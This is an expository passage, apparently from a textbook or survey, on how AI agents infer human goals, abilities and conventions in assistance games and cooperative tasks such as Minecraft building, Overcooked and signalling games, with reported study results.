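In most of the games in earlier sections, both players know the score they are trying to raise. An *assistance game* removes that knowledge from the agent. The two players still share a reward, but it depends on a description of the goal, θ, that only the person knows at the start. The agent tries to maximise

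J = E[ R(s₁, a₁, b₁; θ) + γ · R(s₂, a₂, b₂; θ) + … ]

As before, a is the agent's action and b is the person's, and γ is a number up to 1 that can give later rewards less weight. The agent's policy can depend on everything the agent has seen so far, but not on θ itself, so the agent has to infer the goal from what the person does and help before it is certain.

The human model links the person's actions to the goal. After each action, the agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

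new P(θ) ∝ P(θ) · P(b | s, θ)

In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a person is building one of two Tetris shapes and the robot does not know which. Suppose the person places the right kind of block 80 per cent of the time. Starting from even odds, one block that suits the first shape makes the robot 80 per cent sure of that shape, and a second makes it 94 per cent sure. If the robot instead assumed that people place the right block 99 per cent of the time, a mistake on the first block would make it 99 per cent sure of the wrong shape. Some agents avoid this by estimating the person's reliability (β) as they go.

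Recent papers use more detailed human models. The assistant in *More Than Irrational* (2025) infers a person's cognitive limits while helping them, and takes into account the downside of interrupting them. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies assistance games to conversation. Its assistant uses a language model to predict the user's behaviour, and the researchers test it with a simulated user that behaves differently from this prediction.

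### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had only solved assistance games with about twenty possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The person sees a transparent blueprint of a house, while the assistant sees only the blocks and what the person does. The pair gains a point each time it places or removes a block correctly and loses a point each time it does so incorrectly.

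The study compared eight human models. Two were purely goal-based and learned to build the house efficiently. One of these used reinforcement learning with some randomness, which approximates the Boltzmann model, and the other used a planner. Of the remaining six models, three were clones and three combined a clone with a planner. The table shows the best clone, the combined model built on it, and the two goal-based models.

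| Human model | Loss on real people's actions | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-based, roughly Boltzmann | 12.23 | 99% |
| Goal-based, with a planner | 6.85 | 100% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 41% |
| Clone combined with a planner | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

A loss of 12.23 means the model gave a typical human action a probability of about five in a million, compared with about 14 per cent for the combined model. The goal-based models were given the person's exact goal but still predicted the person's actions very badly. They built far too fast, and because many building orders earn the same reward, the goal is little help in predicting which block a person will place next.

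In the combined model, the planner searches for moves that earn reward, guided by the clone's probabilities. When Laidlaw and colleagues gave the clone more influence, the model's loss fell from 2.28 to 1.91, but the share of the house it finished in ten minutes also fell, from 82 to 65 per cent.

An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing, because its early guesses were usually wrong and lost points. The researchers therefore developed AssistanceZero, in which a network predicts which block belongs at each position and what the person will do next, and a planner uses these predictions to choose the assistant's action. With the combined model as its simulated human partner, the AssistanceZero assistant built 26 per cent of the house, and the simulated person needed 179 building actions instead of 245. An assistant trained to imitate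 an expert human helper built only 3 per cent.

The choice of human model mattered here too. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with the two goal-based models did worst.

The 16 participants built the same house once for practice, and then, in random order, alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with the imitating assistant and with an expert human. They needed fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone, and rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant. They were impressed by how the AssistanceZero assistant learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it removed the other wrong ones itself. Of the AssistanceZero assistants, only the one trained with the combined human model played with real people,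 so the ranking of the human models is based on simulated partners.

### When a nearly correct model infers the wrong goal

No human model will ever be exactly right, and a small error in the model can cause a large error in the goal an agent infers from it. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. For any task with a continuous range of actions, any set of recordings and any assumed human model, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, and whose most likely actions are the recorded ones, but whose goal is very far from the one the agent infers. The squared error in the inferred goal is more than half the largest possible.

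In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. High numbers are best if their goal θ is near 1, and low numbers are best if it is near 0. The agent sees a single choice, 1, and infers that θ is near 1. But θ might be near 0, and the person might wildly overrate a tiny range of numbers next to 1. If that range is narrow enough, they almost never pick from it, so their overall behaviour hardly differs from what the agent's human model predicts. The agent still infers the wrong goal, because the only choice it saw was one of those rare picks.

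Hong and colleagues consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice, because the person's bias has to sit exactly on the recorded actions. They also proved a more hopeful result:

E[ ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ] ≤ (2/c) · E[ KL( π*(· | s; θ*) ‖ π̂(· | s; θ*) ) ]

The left side is the average squared distance between the inferred goal θ̂ and the true goal θ*. On the right, KL measures how far the person's real policy π* is from the assumed policy π̂, averaged over the situations the person visits. Halving this divergence therefore halves the upper limit on the average squared distance.

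The number c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which both policies must satisfy. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. But Hong and colleagues found a simple exception in a 3 by 3 grid, where going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. The result also requires the recordings to point to a single best goal.

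In their experiments, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred goal, which fits the encouraging result. In small grids, simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too much about immediate rewards. In the game Lunar Lander, they misjudged the engine's power or had not finished learning to fly, and the agent had to infer where they were trying to land.

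Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a model to imitate these players and treated this clone as the true human. As they mixed more of the clone into a model of a near-perfect pilot, the inferred landing site became steadily more accurate. This is weaker evidence than it seems that improving a human model improves inference, because the researchers improved the assumed model by mixing in the correct one. In practice, researchers do not have the correct model, and may correct one bias while leaving another in place.

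Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to how Hong and colleagues measure error in the inferred goal. If a person values onion soup 0.01 points above tomato soup and the agent infers the reverse, the two goals are numerically close but lead to opposite choices. Skalse and Abate also note that recordings usually fit more than one goal, and that nobody has shown log-concavity to be typical. They instead use a distance that is zero only when two goals rank every policy in the same order. By that measure, very mild errors in the human model can lead to very large errors in the inferred goal.

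An agent that infers a person's goal with only a small numerical error may still help badly on a new task. Hong and colleagues note that some environments amplify small differences between the inferred goal and the true one, so they could not put a limit on the loss in an unknown environment. Suppose the agent is slightly wrong about how much Ana dislikes tomatoes. The error matters little in a kitchen that rarely uses them, but it could determine what the pair cooks all day in a kitchen where every order could be either soup.

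## Estimating what a person can and cannot do

An agent can carry knowledge of both a person's preferences and their abilities to a new task, but the abilities may change less. If Ana cannot lift a full pot, she cannot lift it in any kitchen or for any recipe. Tisnikar and colleagues therefore describe a partner by a list of yes-or-no abilities, such as "can chop" or "can deliver a dish". A missing ability rules out every plan that needs it, while a preference only affects which of the remaining plans the person chooses. Tisnikar and colleagues also argue that most learned preferences apply only to the task they came from.

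The difference between what a person can do and what they prefer matters when their options change. *Learning Probabilistic Hierarchical Task Networks to Capture User Preferences* (2010) gives the example of a poor graduate student who travels by car but would rather fly, and can when someone else pays. Young children seem to draw a similar distinction. In *Not So Innocent*, when two characters both refused to help, children judged the less competent one to be nicer.

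### Finding the abilities that explain a game

Bayes' rule would require the probability of the whole recorded game under every possible ability list, which is too hard to compute. Tisnikar and colleagues approximate it by simulation:

1. The agent finishes a task with its partner and keeps a record of the states they passed through.
2. It draws 500 ability lists at random.
3. For each list, it plans the same task for both players, as if the partner had exactly those abilities.
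4. It keeps the lists whose plan is close enough to what happened.
5. It adds these to the lists it kept from earlier tasks. If more than half of them include an ability, it assumes the partner has that ability.
6. It plans the next task for both players using the resulting list, but carries out only its own part.

Suppose there are three abilities: handling tomatoes, chopping and delivering. The agent has all three, but Ana can only handle tomatoes. The planner gives each job to the nearest cook who can do it. Each random list includes each ability with 80 per cent probability, the figure Tisnikar and colleagues use in their household test.

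In the first kitchen, the tomatoes and the knife are beside Ana, and the serving hatch is beside the agent. Ana fetches the tomatoes, and the agent chops them and delivers the dish. The table shows the plans that 500 random lists would produce on average.

| Ana can handle tomatoes | Ana can chop | Lists | Who fetches, chops, delivers | Matches the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 320 | Ana, Ana, agent | No |
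| Yes | No | 80 | Ana, agent, agent | Yes |
| No | Yes | 80 | Agent, Ana, agent | No |
| No | No | 20 | Agent, agent, agent | No |

The agent keeps the 80 lists in the second row and correctly concludes that Ana can handle tomatoes but can't chop. Of these lists, 64 include delivering, the same 80 per cent the agent started with, because the agent would deliver the dish in this kitchen whether or not Ana could. The agent therefore wrongly assumes that she can deliver.

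In the second kitchen, the hatch is beside Ana and everything else is beside the agent. The agent plans to leave the delivery to her, but she can't do it, so the agent does all three jobs. This matches the 100 or so lists that leave out delivering. The agent now has 180 lists, of which 89 per cent include tomatoes, 44 per cent chopping and 36 per cent delivering, and all three conclusions are now correct.

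The second game contained no evidence about chopping, but it raised that estimate from 0 to 44 per cent because the method pools the lists from different games instead of keeping only those that fit every game. A third game like the second would raise the estimate to 57 per cent, and the agent would wrongly decide that Ana can chop. Applying Bayes' rule strictly would have left only the correct list after the first two games. However, pooling is less affected when the planner wrongly rejects the correct list in one of the games.

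### Allowing for more than one plan

Comparing a game with a single plan works only if the partner follows that plan. A person may prefer another good plan, or play less than perfectly, and the agent will then reject the correct list. Tisnikar and colleagues' second version of the method makes up to 50 different plans for each list and keeps the list if at least one of them is close to what happened:

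keep list c if min over plans τ for c of distance(τ, recorded game) ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest difference the agent tolerates. This version takes more computing and draws weaker conclusions from what a partner doesn't do. Suppose that, in the first kitchen, a plan in which the agent chops is nearly as good as one in which Ana does. The planner will then include it among the plans for an Ana who can chop, so the lists in the first row match the game too. The agent keeps 400 lists, 80 per cent of which include chopping, the same share as before the game. The single-plan version correctly concluded that Ana can't chop, but only because it assumed she would have chopped if she could.

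### A simulated household

Tisnikar and colleagues first tested the single-plan version with a robot and a simulated person tidying a flat. The 20 abilities covered moving to, picking up, putting down and washing objects in each of five rooms. One type of partner could go anywhere but handle objects only in the kitchen and bathroom. The other could do everything except put objects down in the bedroom and living room.

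This test suits the single-plan version because the robot knows how much effort each job takes each player. Handling a plate, for instance, takes the person 1 unit of effort and the robot 4, so one way of sharing the work is usually clearly best. Whenever the robot's next action conflicted with the person's plan, the person corrected it.

In each of 20 runs, the pair did five tasks in a row. By the end, the robot's list of the person's abilities had almost no errors with either type of partner. The person corrected about 75 per cent of the robot's actions at first, but this fell to below 30 per cent with the more able partner and below 5 per cent with the less able one. A robot that counted only the abilities it had seen the person use learned more slowly, and one that assumed the person had every ability did not learn at all.

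The robot probably coordinated better with the less able partner because there were fewer ways to share the work. If two cooks can both do three jobs, they can divide them in eight ways. If one of them cannot chop, four ways remain, and if she also cannot deliver, two remain. So even a perfect list of what a partner can do leaves several possible divisions, and it leaves more when the partner is more able. Tisnikar and colleagues also point out that the robot and the person sometimes agreed on who should do a job but not on when.

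### Simulated kitchens

In Overcooked, good plans are harder to tell apart. Tisnikar and colleagues used ten abilities: handling each of three vegetables, two plates and two knives, chopping, delivering, and moving out of the way. The agent learned about its partner on five of the nine combinations of layout and recipe, and the researchers then tested its plans on the other four.

After five tasks, the agent was wrong about 18 to 20 per cent of the abilities. It assigned its partner far fewer impossible actions than an agent that assumed full ability, and its plans for the four new tasks were more feasible. But some of this advantage may come from the planning method. The learning agent searched for a plan with a tool that filtered out impossible actions, while the other agent followed a policy trained in advance with a fully able partner.

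Agreement with the partner barely improved. The share of corrected actions hardly changed with a partner who couldn't handle vegetables or one who could neither chop nor deliver. It fell slightly with a partner who could neither handle plates nor deliver. If Ana can fetch both lettuce and plates, a list of her abilities doesn't determine which she will fetch first. That depends on her preferences or on a convention with her partner.

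### Recordings of people

Tisnikar and colleagues then recorded 15 people playing 15 games each, five for each type of partner, for 225 recordings in total. The game stopped players from doing certain things and listed these restrictions on the screen. The assistant showed its next action, which the player could override. It followed a fixed policy trained with fully able partners. The researchers estimated the players' abilities afterwards from the recordings.

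The single-plan version usually kept fewer than 10 of its 500 lists per task, because people rarely played as the planner predicted. In some kitchens everyone used the same strategy, but strategies often differed considerably when the recipe had three ingredients. The many-plan version still had 120 to 175 lists after five tasks.

The table gives the share of the ten abilities that each version got wrong. The last column shows the error from assuming that everyone can do everything. Tisnikar and colleagues do not report this comparison for the human recordings, but it follows from their ability list.

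| What the player could not do | Single plan | Many plans | Assume full ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle vegetables | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Chop or deliver | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| Handle plates or deliver | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

The first and third types lack three of the ten abilities. The second lacks two, or four if a player who cannot chop also counts as unable to use the two knives.

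Using many plans was much more accurate than using one, but only about as accurate as assuming full ability. Using one plan was less accurate than assuming full ability in every row, and for two of the three types it was about as accurate as tossing a coin for each ability.

Two agents with the same error rate can make different mistakes. An agent that assumes full ability overlooks every limitation, so it may wait for a dish that its partner cannot deliver. The many-plan version may have found some limitations but wrongly ruled out some abilities, which would lead an agent to take over jobs that its partner could do. The error rates do not show which mistakes it made. Because the assistant never used the estimates, the study also does not show whether they would have helped anyone.

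### Clues in the other player's behaviour

In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the many-plan version on tasks where two simulated robots carry an object together. A helper first watches a demonstrator robot work with a second robot whose physical limits are hidden. The helper then replaces the demonstrator on a new task where obstacles block the direct route.

The helper can see what the limited robot did, but not what else it could have done. The demonstrator can also hide one of the robot's limits by making up for it, though the extra effort is a clue. If Ana is standing beside the knife but her colleague crosses the kitchen to chop, Ana probably can't chop.

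Ye and colleagues use this clue by predicting both robots' actions under each possible set of limits. As in the Boltzmann model, better actions are more likely, but each robot also takes into account what the other will probably do. The helper favours the limits that make both robots' recorded actions most likely. With fixed robot arms, using both robots' behaviour roughly halved the error compared with using only the limited robot's.

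The table shows how often the pair succeeded on the new tasks, out of 27 attempts in each setting.

| What the helper knows about its partner | Rod on a flat surface | Two fixed arms | Two arms on moving bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing learned from watching | 52% | 0% | 26% |
| Estimate from the many-plan version | 56% | 44% | 37% |
| Estimate from both robots' actions | 93% | 85% | 63% |
| The true limits | 96% | 89% | 70% |

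A clone of the demonstrator had some success when there were no obstacles, but it failed every time when there were. The helper has to know its partner's limits to plan a movement it has never seen the partner make.

With the fixed arms, the many-plan version had an average error of 0.074 however many demonstrations it received. Assuming no restrictions at all would give the same average error, because the three test robots had one, one and two of the 18 possible restrictions. The human recordings showed the same pattern.

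The comparison favours Ye and colleagues' method because their robots followed the same model that the method used to interpret their behaviour, and the true limits were always among the candidates. The many-plan version also received only the sequence of states, not the actions. No people took part, and people are unlikely to fit the model so well.

### Goals, corrections and practice

Tisnikar and colleagues assume that the agent knows the goal. Without that knowledge, an agent that sees Ana leave the tomatoes alone can't tell whether she is unable to handle them or is cooking something else. Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, had a robot infer the goal and the person's abilities together, during the task itself. They describe an ability as a probability of success, estimated from counts:

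P(success) = successes / (successes + failures)

The counts start from an initial assumption, and the robot updates them after each attempt.

In Lee and colleagues' experiment, a person and a robot filled a shopping list that only the person knew. The person couldn't pick up a cleaning product, and the robot couldn't pick up small sweets. The list changed in each of five rounds, but the robot kept its estimates of the person's abilities, so the experiment was a small test of working with a familiar partner on a new goal. The researchers analysed data from 24 of the 28 participants. In the last three rounds, pairs earned significantly more with this robot than with one that inferred only the goal (p = .002), and participants reported more trust in it.

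A failed attempt is much clearer evidence of a limit than no attempt, and in this experiment people could also signal that they wanted an item but couldn't pick it up. Tisnikar and colleagues' simulated partner knows its own limits, so it has no reason to try something impossible. Many real limits are less clear-cut. *Constrained Human-AI Cooperation* (Du, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) simulates a child whose chance of picking up an object falls gradually as the object gets further out of reach.

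Tisnikar and colleagues also assume that the person corrects the agent whenever their plans conflict. If Ana politely goes along with a bad plan, the recording reflects what the agent believed about her instead of what she can do. People differ in how readily they comply with a robot. In *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, 2024), a robot estimated each person's willingness to comply during a game, and adapting to that estimate improved the team's performance (p < .001).

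Both versions of the method treat abilities as fixed, but the single-plan version can cope with a sudden change. When Tisnikar and colleagues swapped one type of simulated partner for another after five tasks, the error eventually fell to about 0.1. Gradual improvement may be harder to notice. *Optimizing competence in the service of collaboration* points out that people get better at jobs they do often. An agent that decides Ana can't chop will do the chopping itself, so she can't practise or show that the agent is wrong.

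The agent also updates its list only between tasks, so a mistake about Ana lasts at least until the end of the current task. The list applies only to the activity the researchers wrote it for. The ten kitchen abilities carry over from one recipe to another, but the agent can't use them to tell whether Ana can put a blanket away in the bedroom.

### Abilities that belong to the body

A description of the person's body can apply to more activities. *GRACE* (Liu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) takes scores that occupational therapists already use, based on tasks such as gripping objects and touching the back of the head, and predicts which positions a person's arm can reach. The robot doesn't have to infer ability from how someone shares work with a partner, so it needn't work out whether they couldn't do a job or chose to leave it to someone else.

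Liu and colleagues trained the model on the arm movements of 11 people, recorded with and without resistance bands that imitated common medical conditions. In simulation, a robot used the same kind of prediction to help with handing over objects, guiding an arm stretch, dressing and bathing. Compared with assuming the same reach for everyone, this gave a better balance between completing the task and letting people use their own abilities.

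Five of the participants then put the bands back on and took objects from a real robot. They succeeded more often when the robot used the personal prediction than when it assumed they could reach 30 centimetres from their resting position (p = .002). They also felt they used their own abilities more with the personal prediction than when the robot assumed a reach of only 10 centimetres (p = .005). An agent that overestimates people's abilities sets them tasks they cannot do, and underestimating them leads it to take over what they could have done themselves.

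The predictions were less tailored to individuals than this suggests, since among people with the same simulated condition, the model did no better than one that ignored individual scores.

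## Separating a pair's conventions from the rules of the task

If Ana and an agent can both chop and deliver, their abilities don't determine who does which. The pair may have already settled on an arrangement, and an agent that remembers it could use it again in the next kitchen. But the agent first has to know which of its habits with Ana were arrangements and which were the only way to make soup. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, built an agent that learns a pair's conventions separately from the rules of the task.

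### One pair, two tasks

In each round of their simplest game, both players see the same context, and each pulls one of four arms without knowing which one the other will pull. If both pull the same arm and it carries a prize, the pair scores a point.

Suppose in the first task, only arm 1 has a prize in context A, while arms 2 and 4 both have one in context B. Ana and the agent pull arm 1 in context A straight away, because under the rules it is the only arm that wins. In context B they have to guess, and they match half the time. After a few rounds they happen to match on arm 2, and they keep choosing it from then on. This choice is a convention, because arm 4 would have worked just as well.

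In the second task, the prize in context A moves to arm 3, and context B is unchanged. An agent that repeats its old behaviour still matches Ana in context B, but pulls a worthless arm in context A. An agent that knows the new rules but has forgotten its convention with Ana chooses correctly in context A but has to guess again in context B. Over one round of each context, the first agent scores 1 and the second averages 1.5. An agent that uses both the new rules and the old convention scores 2.

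Shih and colleagues assume that a partner's action depends on the state, the value of each action there if the agent responds as well as possible, and the partner's convention, which is a fixed rule for choosing an action based on those values. Under this assumption, the partner acts the same way in any state where the values are the same in both tasks, but their behaviour in the old task doesn't predict what they will do in states where the values have changed.

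This condition is harder to meet in tasks with many steps. A round of the arms game ends after one pull, so moving the prize in context A doesn't affect context B. In a kitchen, the value of picking up an onion includes the reward from any soup it may lead to, so a new recipe changes the values of actions in almost every situation.

### What people carried over

To see whether people keep their conventions, Shih and colleagues had 23 pairs play the game from separate rooms. The players saw each other's choice after every try but could not otherwise communicate. They had five tries at each of three contexts, then went straight to a second task with the same partner. The table shows how many pairs scored on their first try, counted from the published list of every pair's choices.

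| Context | Good arms, first task | Good arms, second task | Scored at first try, first task | Scored at first try, second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 22 | 21 |
| B | 3 and 4 | 1 and 2 | 9 | 11 |
| C | 2 and 4 | 2 and 4 | 13 | 22 |

In context C, where the good arms stayed the same, all but one pair matched immediately. In context B, where the pair had to choose between two different arms, 11 pairs matched, about as many as would be expected from guessing.

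The individual choices suggest that the improvement in context C came from the pairs' own history. By the end of the first task, 18 pairs had settled on arm 2 there and four on arm 4. In the second task, 21 of these 22 pairs returned to their arm immediately, including all four that had settled on arm 4, whose choice cannot be explained by a general preference for arm 2.

Carrying a habit over can also hurt a pair's score. In context A, both members of one pair pulled arm 1 again after the prize had moved to arm 3, so they scored nothing even though they had coordinated on the same arm.

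The study made conventions easy to reuse, because the second task came immediately after the first and looked almost identical. It shows that people reuse a convention when they face the same choice again, but it doesn't show how long they remember the convention or whether they would recognise the same choice in a different setting.

### A module for the task and one for each partner

Shih and colleagues' agent is a network in two parts. A single *task module*, shared by all partners, receives the state s. It outputs a probability for each action, g(a | s), and a list of numbers, z, that describes the situation. Each partner i has a separate *partner module*, which receives only z and outputs its own probabilities, h_i(a | z). These are probabilities for the agent's actions with that partner, so the module stores how to respond to Ana, not a prediction of what she will do. The agent multiplies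 the two sets of probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1:

π_i(a | s) = g(a | s) · h_i(a | z) / Z_i

where Z_i is the sum of the products over all actions. The table gives an invented example for context B.

| Arm | Task module | Ana's module | Product | Agent's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.7 | 0.343 | 87% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.3% |
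| 4 | 0.49 | 0.1 | 0.049 | 12% |

The task module rules out arms 1 and 3, and Ana's module determines the choice between the other two. Because the agent multiplies the two modules' probabilities, either module can make an action very unlikely by giving it a probability near zero.

Nothing so far makes the modules divide the work this way. The task module could give every arm the same probability and leave each partner module to learn the whole game. The agent would score just as well with its old partners, but it would have to start from nothing with a new one. Shih and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the training loss:

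D(s) = Σ_a | g(a | s) − (1/n) Σ_i π_i(a | s) |

The second term is the agent's average response over its n training partners. If three of four partners use arm 2 in context B and one uses arm 4, the average is 75 per cent for arm 2 and 25 per cent for arm 4. A task module that gives these two arms 50 per cent each incurs a penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. In context A every partner uses the same arm, so the penalty pushes the task module towards giving that arm 100 per cent. The weight λ sets how strongly the penalty counts against the game's reward.

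Shih and colleagues prove a lemma that explains why the average is worth storing. In any one state, the average captures all the information about how likely each best response is to be right for a new partner from the same population. The proof assumes that the agent is deterministic, meaning that it always answers a given partner action with the same action of its own. Without that assumption, an average of 50 per cent each for arms 2 and 4 could mean that half the partners require arm 2 and half require arm 4, or that the agent chooses between the two at random with every partner.

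When a new partner arrives, the agent keeps its task module, which already encodes which arms are worth trying. It then adds an untrained partner module and trains both.

A new task takes more preparation. Suppose the agent has modules for ten partners from the first task. It retrains the task module on the second task with five of them, keeping their partner modules frozen. Because the frozen modules still respond to z as they did before, training pushes the task module to keep producing the same z for situations that haven't changed. The agent then combines the retrained task module with the other five partner modules and plays the new task with those partners without first practising it with them.

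So the agent needs practice on the new task with partners it already knows. A robot that has worked in several homes might get this practice, but a robot that has only worked with Ana would have to practise the new task with her.

### Tests with artificial partners

Shih and colleagues compared the agent with three others: a single network shared by all partners, a modular network without the penalty, and a network trained with a standard method for adapting quickly. Some partners were trained through self-play, and others were hand-designed programs that stuck to one convention.

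The arms game has four contexts and eight arms, and one to four of the contexts have two good arms. In the second game, two players rebuild a pattern of one red and one blue block on a 2 by 2 grid. Only the agent sees the pattern, but only its partner can move the blue block, so the agent has to use its own moves to show where the blue block goes. For example, one hand-designed partner might place blue in the top right whenever the agent starts by placing red in the top left. The third game is a small version of Hanabi with one colour and five ranks.

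The agent with the penalty generally adapted best to new partners, including those in the arms game that the researchers built from participants' choices. With λ at 0.5, the task module's probabilities came close to the true averages. Even without the penalty, they were closer than those of the other methods, so sharing one module among all partners already partly separates conventions from rules.

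For the test on new tasks, the researchers moved the prize in contexts with one good arm and did not change the contexts with two. In the block game, they changed where the red block had to go but not what the partner had to do. In both games, the agent did better than the modular network that lacked the penalty. But all the partners in this test were hand-designed to keep their conventions, so the result shows only that the agent can use a convention when it persists. The researchers left Hanabi out because they saw no straightforward way to design varied partners for it, or to change the game while keeping the same equally good options.

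The method also requires both tasks to have the same states and actions, so only the rewards can differ. Shih and colleagues introduce their work with the example of old friends who take up a new sport and coordinate better than strangers would. Their agent couldn't do this, because its partner modules can only choose among the actions of the old game. The agent also has to be told who its partner is, which is reasonable in a household. But a partner module would record an inability in the same way as a convention, so Ana's module would be wrong as soon as she learned to chop.

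### From one partner to a community

The penalty separates what all partners have in common from what is peculiar to one, so it doesn't separate a convention that every partner shares from a rule of the task. That difference matters when the task changes. In a country where everyone drives on the right, for example, the average best response is to drive on the right, with near certainty. The task module would store this exactly as it stores the only good arm in context A, although the rules of driving don't require it.

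People seem to track both a pair's conventions and the rules of the task. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) studies this with a game in which a speaker describes an abstract shape so that a listener can pick it out. The speaker might start with "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and shorten it to "martini" after a few rounds. When a new listener arrives, the speaker goes back to a long description.

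Two simple theories each explain half of this. If people kept one set of expectations for everybody, they would go on saying "martini" to the new listener. If they kept entirely separate expectations for each partner, they would start from scratch every time, and a community could never acquire shared words. Hawkins and colleagues propose a model with two levels:

P(φ, Θ | D) ∝ P(D | φ) · P(φ | Θ) · P(Θ)

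Here φ is what words mean to the current partner, Θ describes what they tend to mean across the community, and D is what has happened with this partner so far. When there is little data, the speaker relies on what words tend to mean in the community. As evidence about the partner builds up, it overrides those expectations. One partner's usage is weak evidence about the community, because that partner may be unusual, but if several partners use the same word, the next one is likely to use it too.

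The model predicts that descriptions will lengthen at each change of partner, but start a little shorter with each new partner than with the one before. Hawkins and colleagues tested this with 92 people in 23 groups of four, in which everyone played 16 rounds with each of the other three members. Both predictions held (p < .001 for each). Members of a group also converged on the same words, while different groups settled on different ones, which would not be explained by people just getting better at describing shapes.

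An agent built on this model would start by doing what most people expect when it works with a new person, and would hesitate to assume that everyone shares one person's habits.

### Rules that cover many situations

Shih and colleagues assume that a partner's choices in different states are independent, but their own study suggests they are related. In the first task, 22 pairs settled on an arm in both context B and context C. Sixteen took the lower-numbered good arm both times, four took the higher-numbered one both times, and only two took the lower-numbered arm in one context and the higher-numbered arm in the other. This much consistency would be very unlikely if a pair's choices in the two contexts were unrelated.

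These rules did not always carry over to the new task. Of the 16 pairs that had twice settled on the lower-numbered arm, only three had both players choose the lower-numbered arm on the first try in the new context B. The pairs' choices may have followed a pattern that neither player thought of as a rule.

When people can talk, they do make explicit rules. In *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms*, Yu and Thompson (2026) had pairs choose spaces in a car park where the colours, prices and available spaces changed every round. Players paid a high price if they chose the same space, and both got a discount if they chose different spaces of the same colour. After discussing the game, some pairs agreed that one player would take the cheapest space of any colour that appeared at least twice, the other would take the next cheapest of that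 colour, and they would swap roles each round. A rule like this applies to car parks the pair has never seen. In the second half of the game, the 58 pairs earned the discount in 72 per cent of rounds and chose the same space in 9 per cent.

Yu and Thompson then taught one of three such rules to each of 1,348 new players and paired them up. The table shows how many pairs ended up using a rule that either player had been taught.

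| | Could chat halfway through | Could not chat |
|---|---|---|
| Both learned the same rule | 59% | 24% |
| Each learned a different rule | 52% | 11% |

Chatting for up to five minutes made more difference than having learned the same rule. Of the pairs that did well despite having different rules and no chat, 38 per cent had fallen back on a simpler rule, such as one player always taking the cheaper space. Most of the agents described so far cannot talk to their partners, so they have to work out a rule like this from behaviour alone.

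Names also extend to new cases, though less dramatically. Hawkins and colleagues had suggested keeping the partner fixed and changing what the pair talks about. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (Ji, Bergey and colleagues, 2025) did this with 151 pairs. The partners separately described 20 abstract shapes, played a naming game with ten other shapes, and then described the first 20 again. Their descriptions of those 20 shapes, which they had never discussed, became slightly more alike. People also reused more of their wording from the game when a new shape looked more like one from it. It is less certain that the conventions caused the descriptions to become more alike, because the increase was only a little larger for shapes that resembled the ones a pair had named repeatedly.

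A convention can also apply to a larger piece of the task. In *Gesturing Toward Abstraction* (Maeda, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026), people told a partner how to build scenes from blocks. At first they gave instructions block by block, but by the fourth repetition many were using names for whole towers, such as "upside down U". Such a name still works when the tower appears elsewhere, whereas "one spot to the left" depends on the scene. An agent that stores conventions state by state would have to learn the name separately for each place the tower appears.

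### Agreeing on the spot

Instead of relying on remembered conventions, an agent could reach a new agreement each time. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, try this with MATE, a method based on how people follow each other's gaze. In their test game, two players have seven steps in which they can point at cards, and then they must privately choose the same card out of five.

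Self-play agents solve this with a convention such as "always green", which fails with a stranger. Other-play, the method Hu and colleagues proposed for their lever game, prevents such conventions by training each agent with a copy that sees the colours and positions shuffled. But the agents then have no basis for choosing, so they match only one time in five, even with their own copies.

MATE adds a signal from within the game. Each agent's network has an attention map, which shows how much weight it is giving to each part of the image, and the agent receives its partner's latest map as an input. Training also reduces

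loss = −Σ_e q(e) · ln p(e)

where p(e) is the share of the agent's attention on object e, and q(e) is the share that the partner will give it in the coming steps, with the nearest steps counting most. The agents learn to look where their partner is about to look, and their attention gradually converges on one card.

| Game | Self-play, with own copy | Self-play, with a stranger | MATE, with own copy | MATE, with a stranger |
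|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a card | 1.00 | about 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Collecting apples together | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| OvercookedV2 | 168 | 104 | 143 | 132 |

In the card game, strangers' performance fell to chance when Benintendi and colleagues removed the shuffling, the partner's map or the loss on objects. The lead in OvercookedV2 is less secure, because self-play with much more randomness in its choices scored 125 with strangers, with a wide margin of error. The two cooks could see part of the same area in only about 262 of the 400 timesteps, so shared attention had fewer chances to help.

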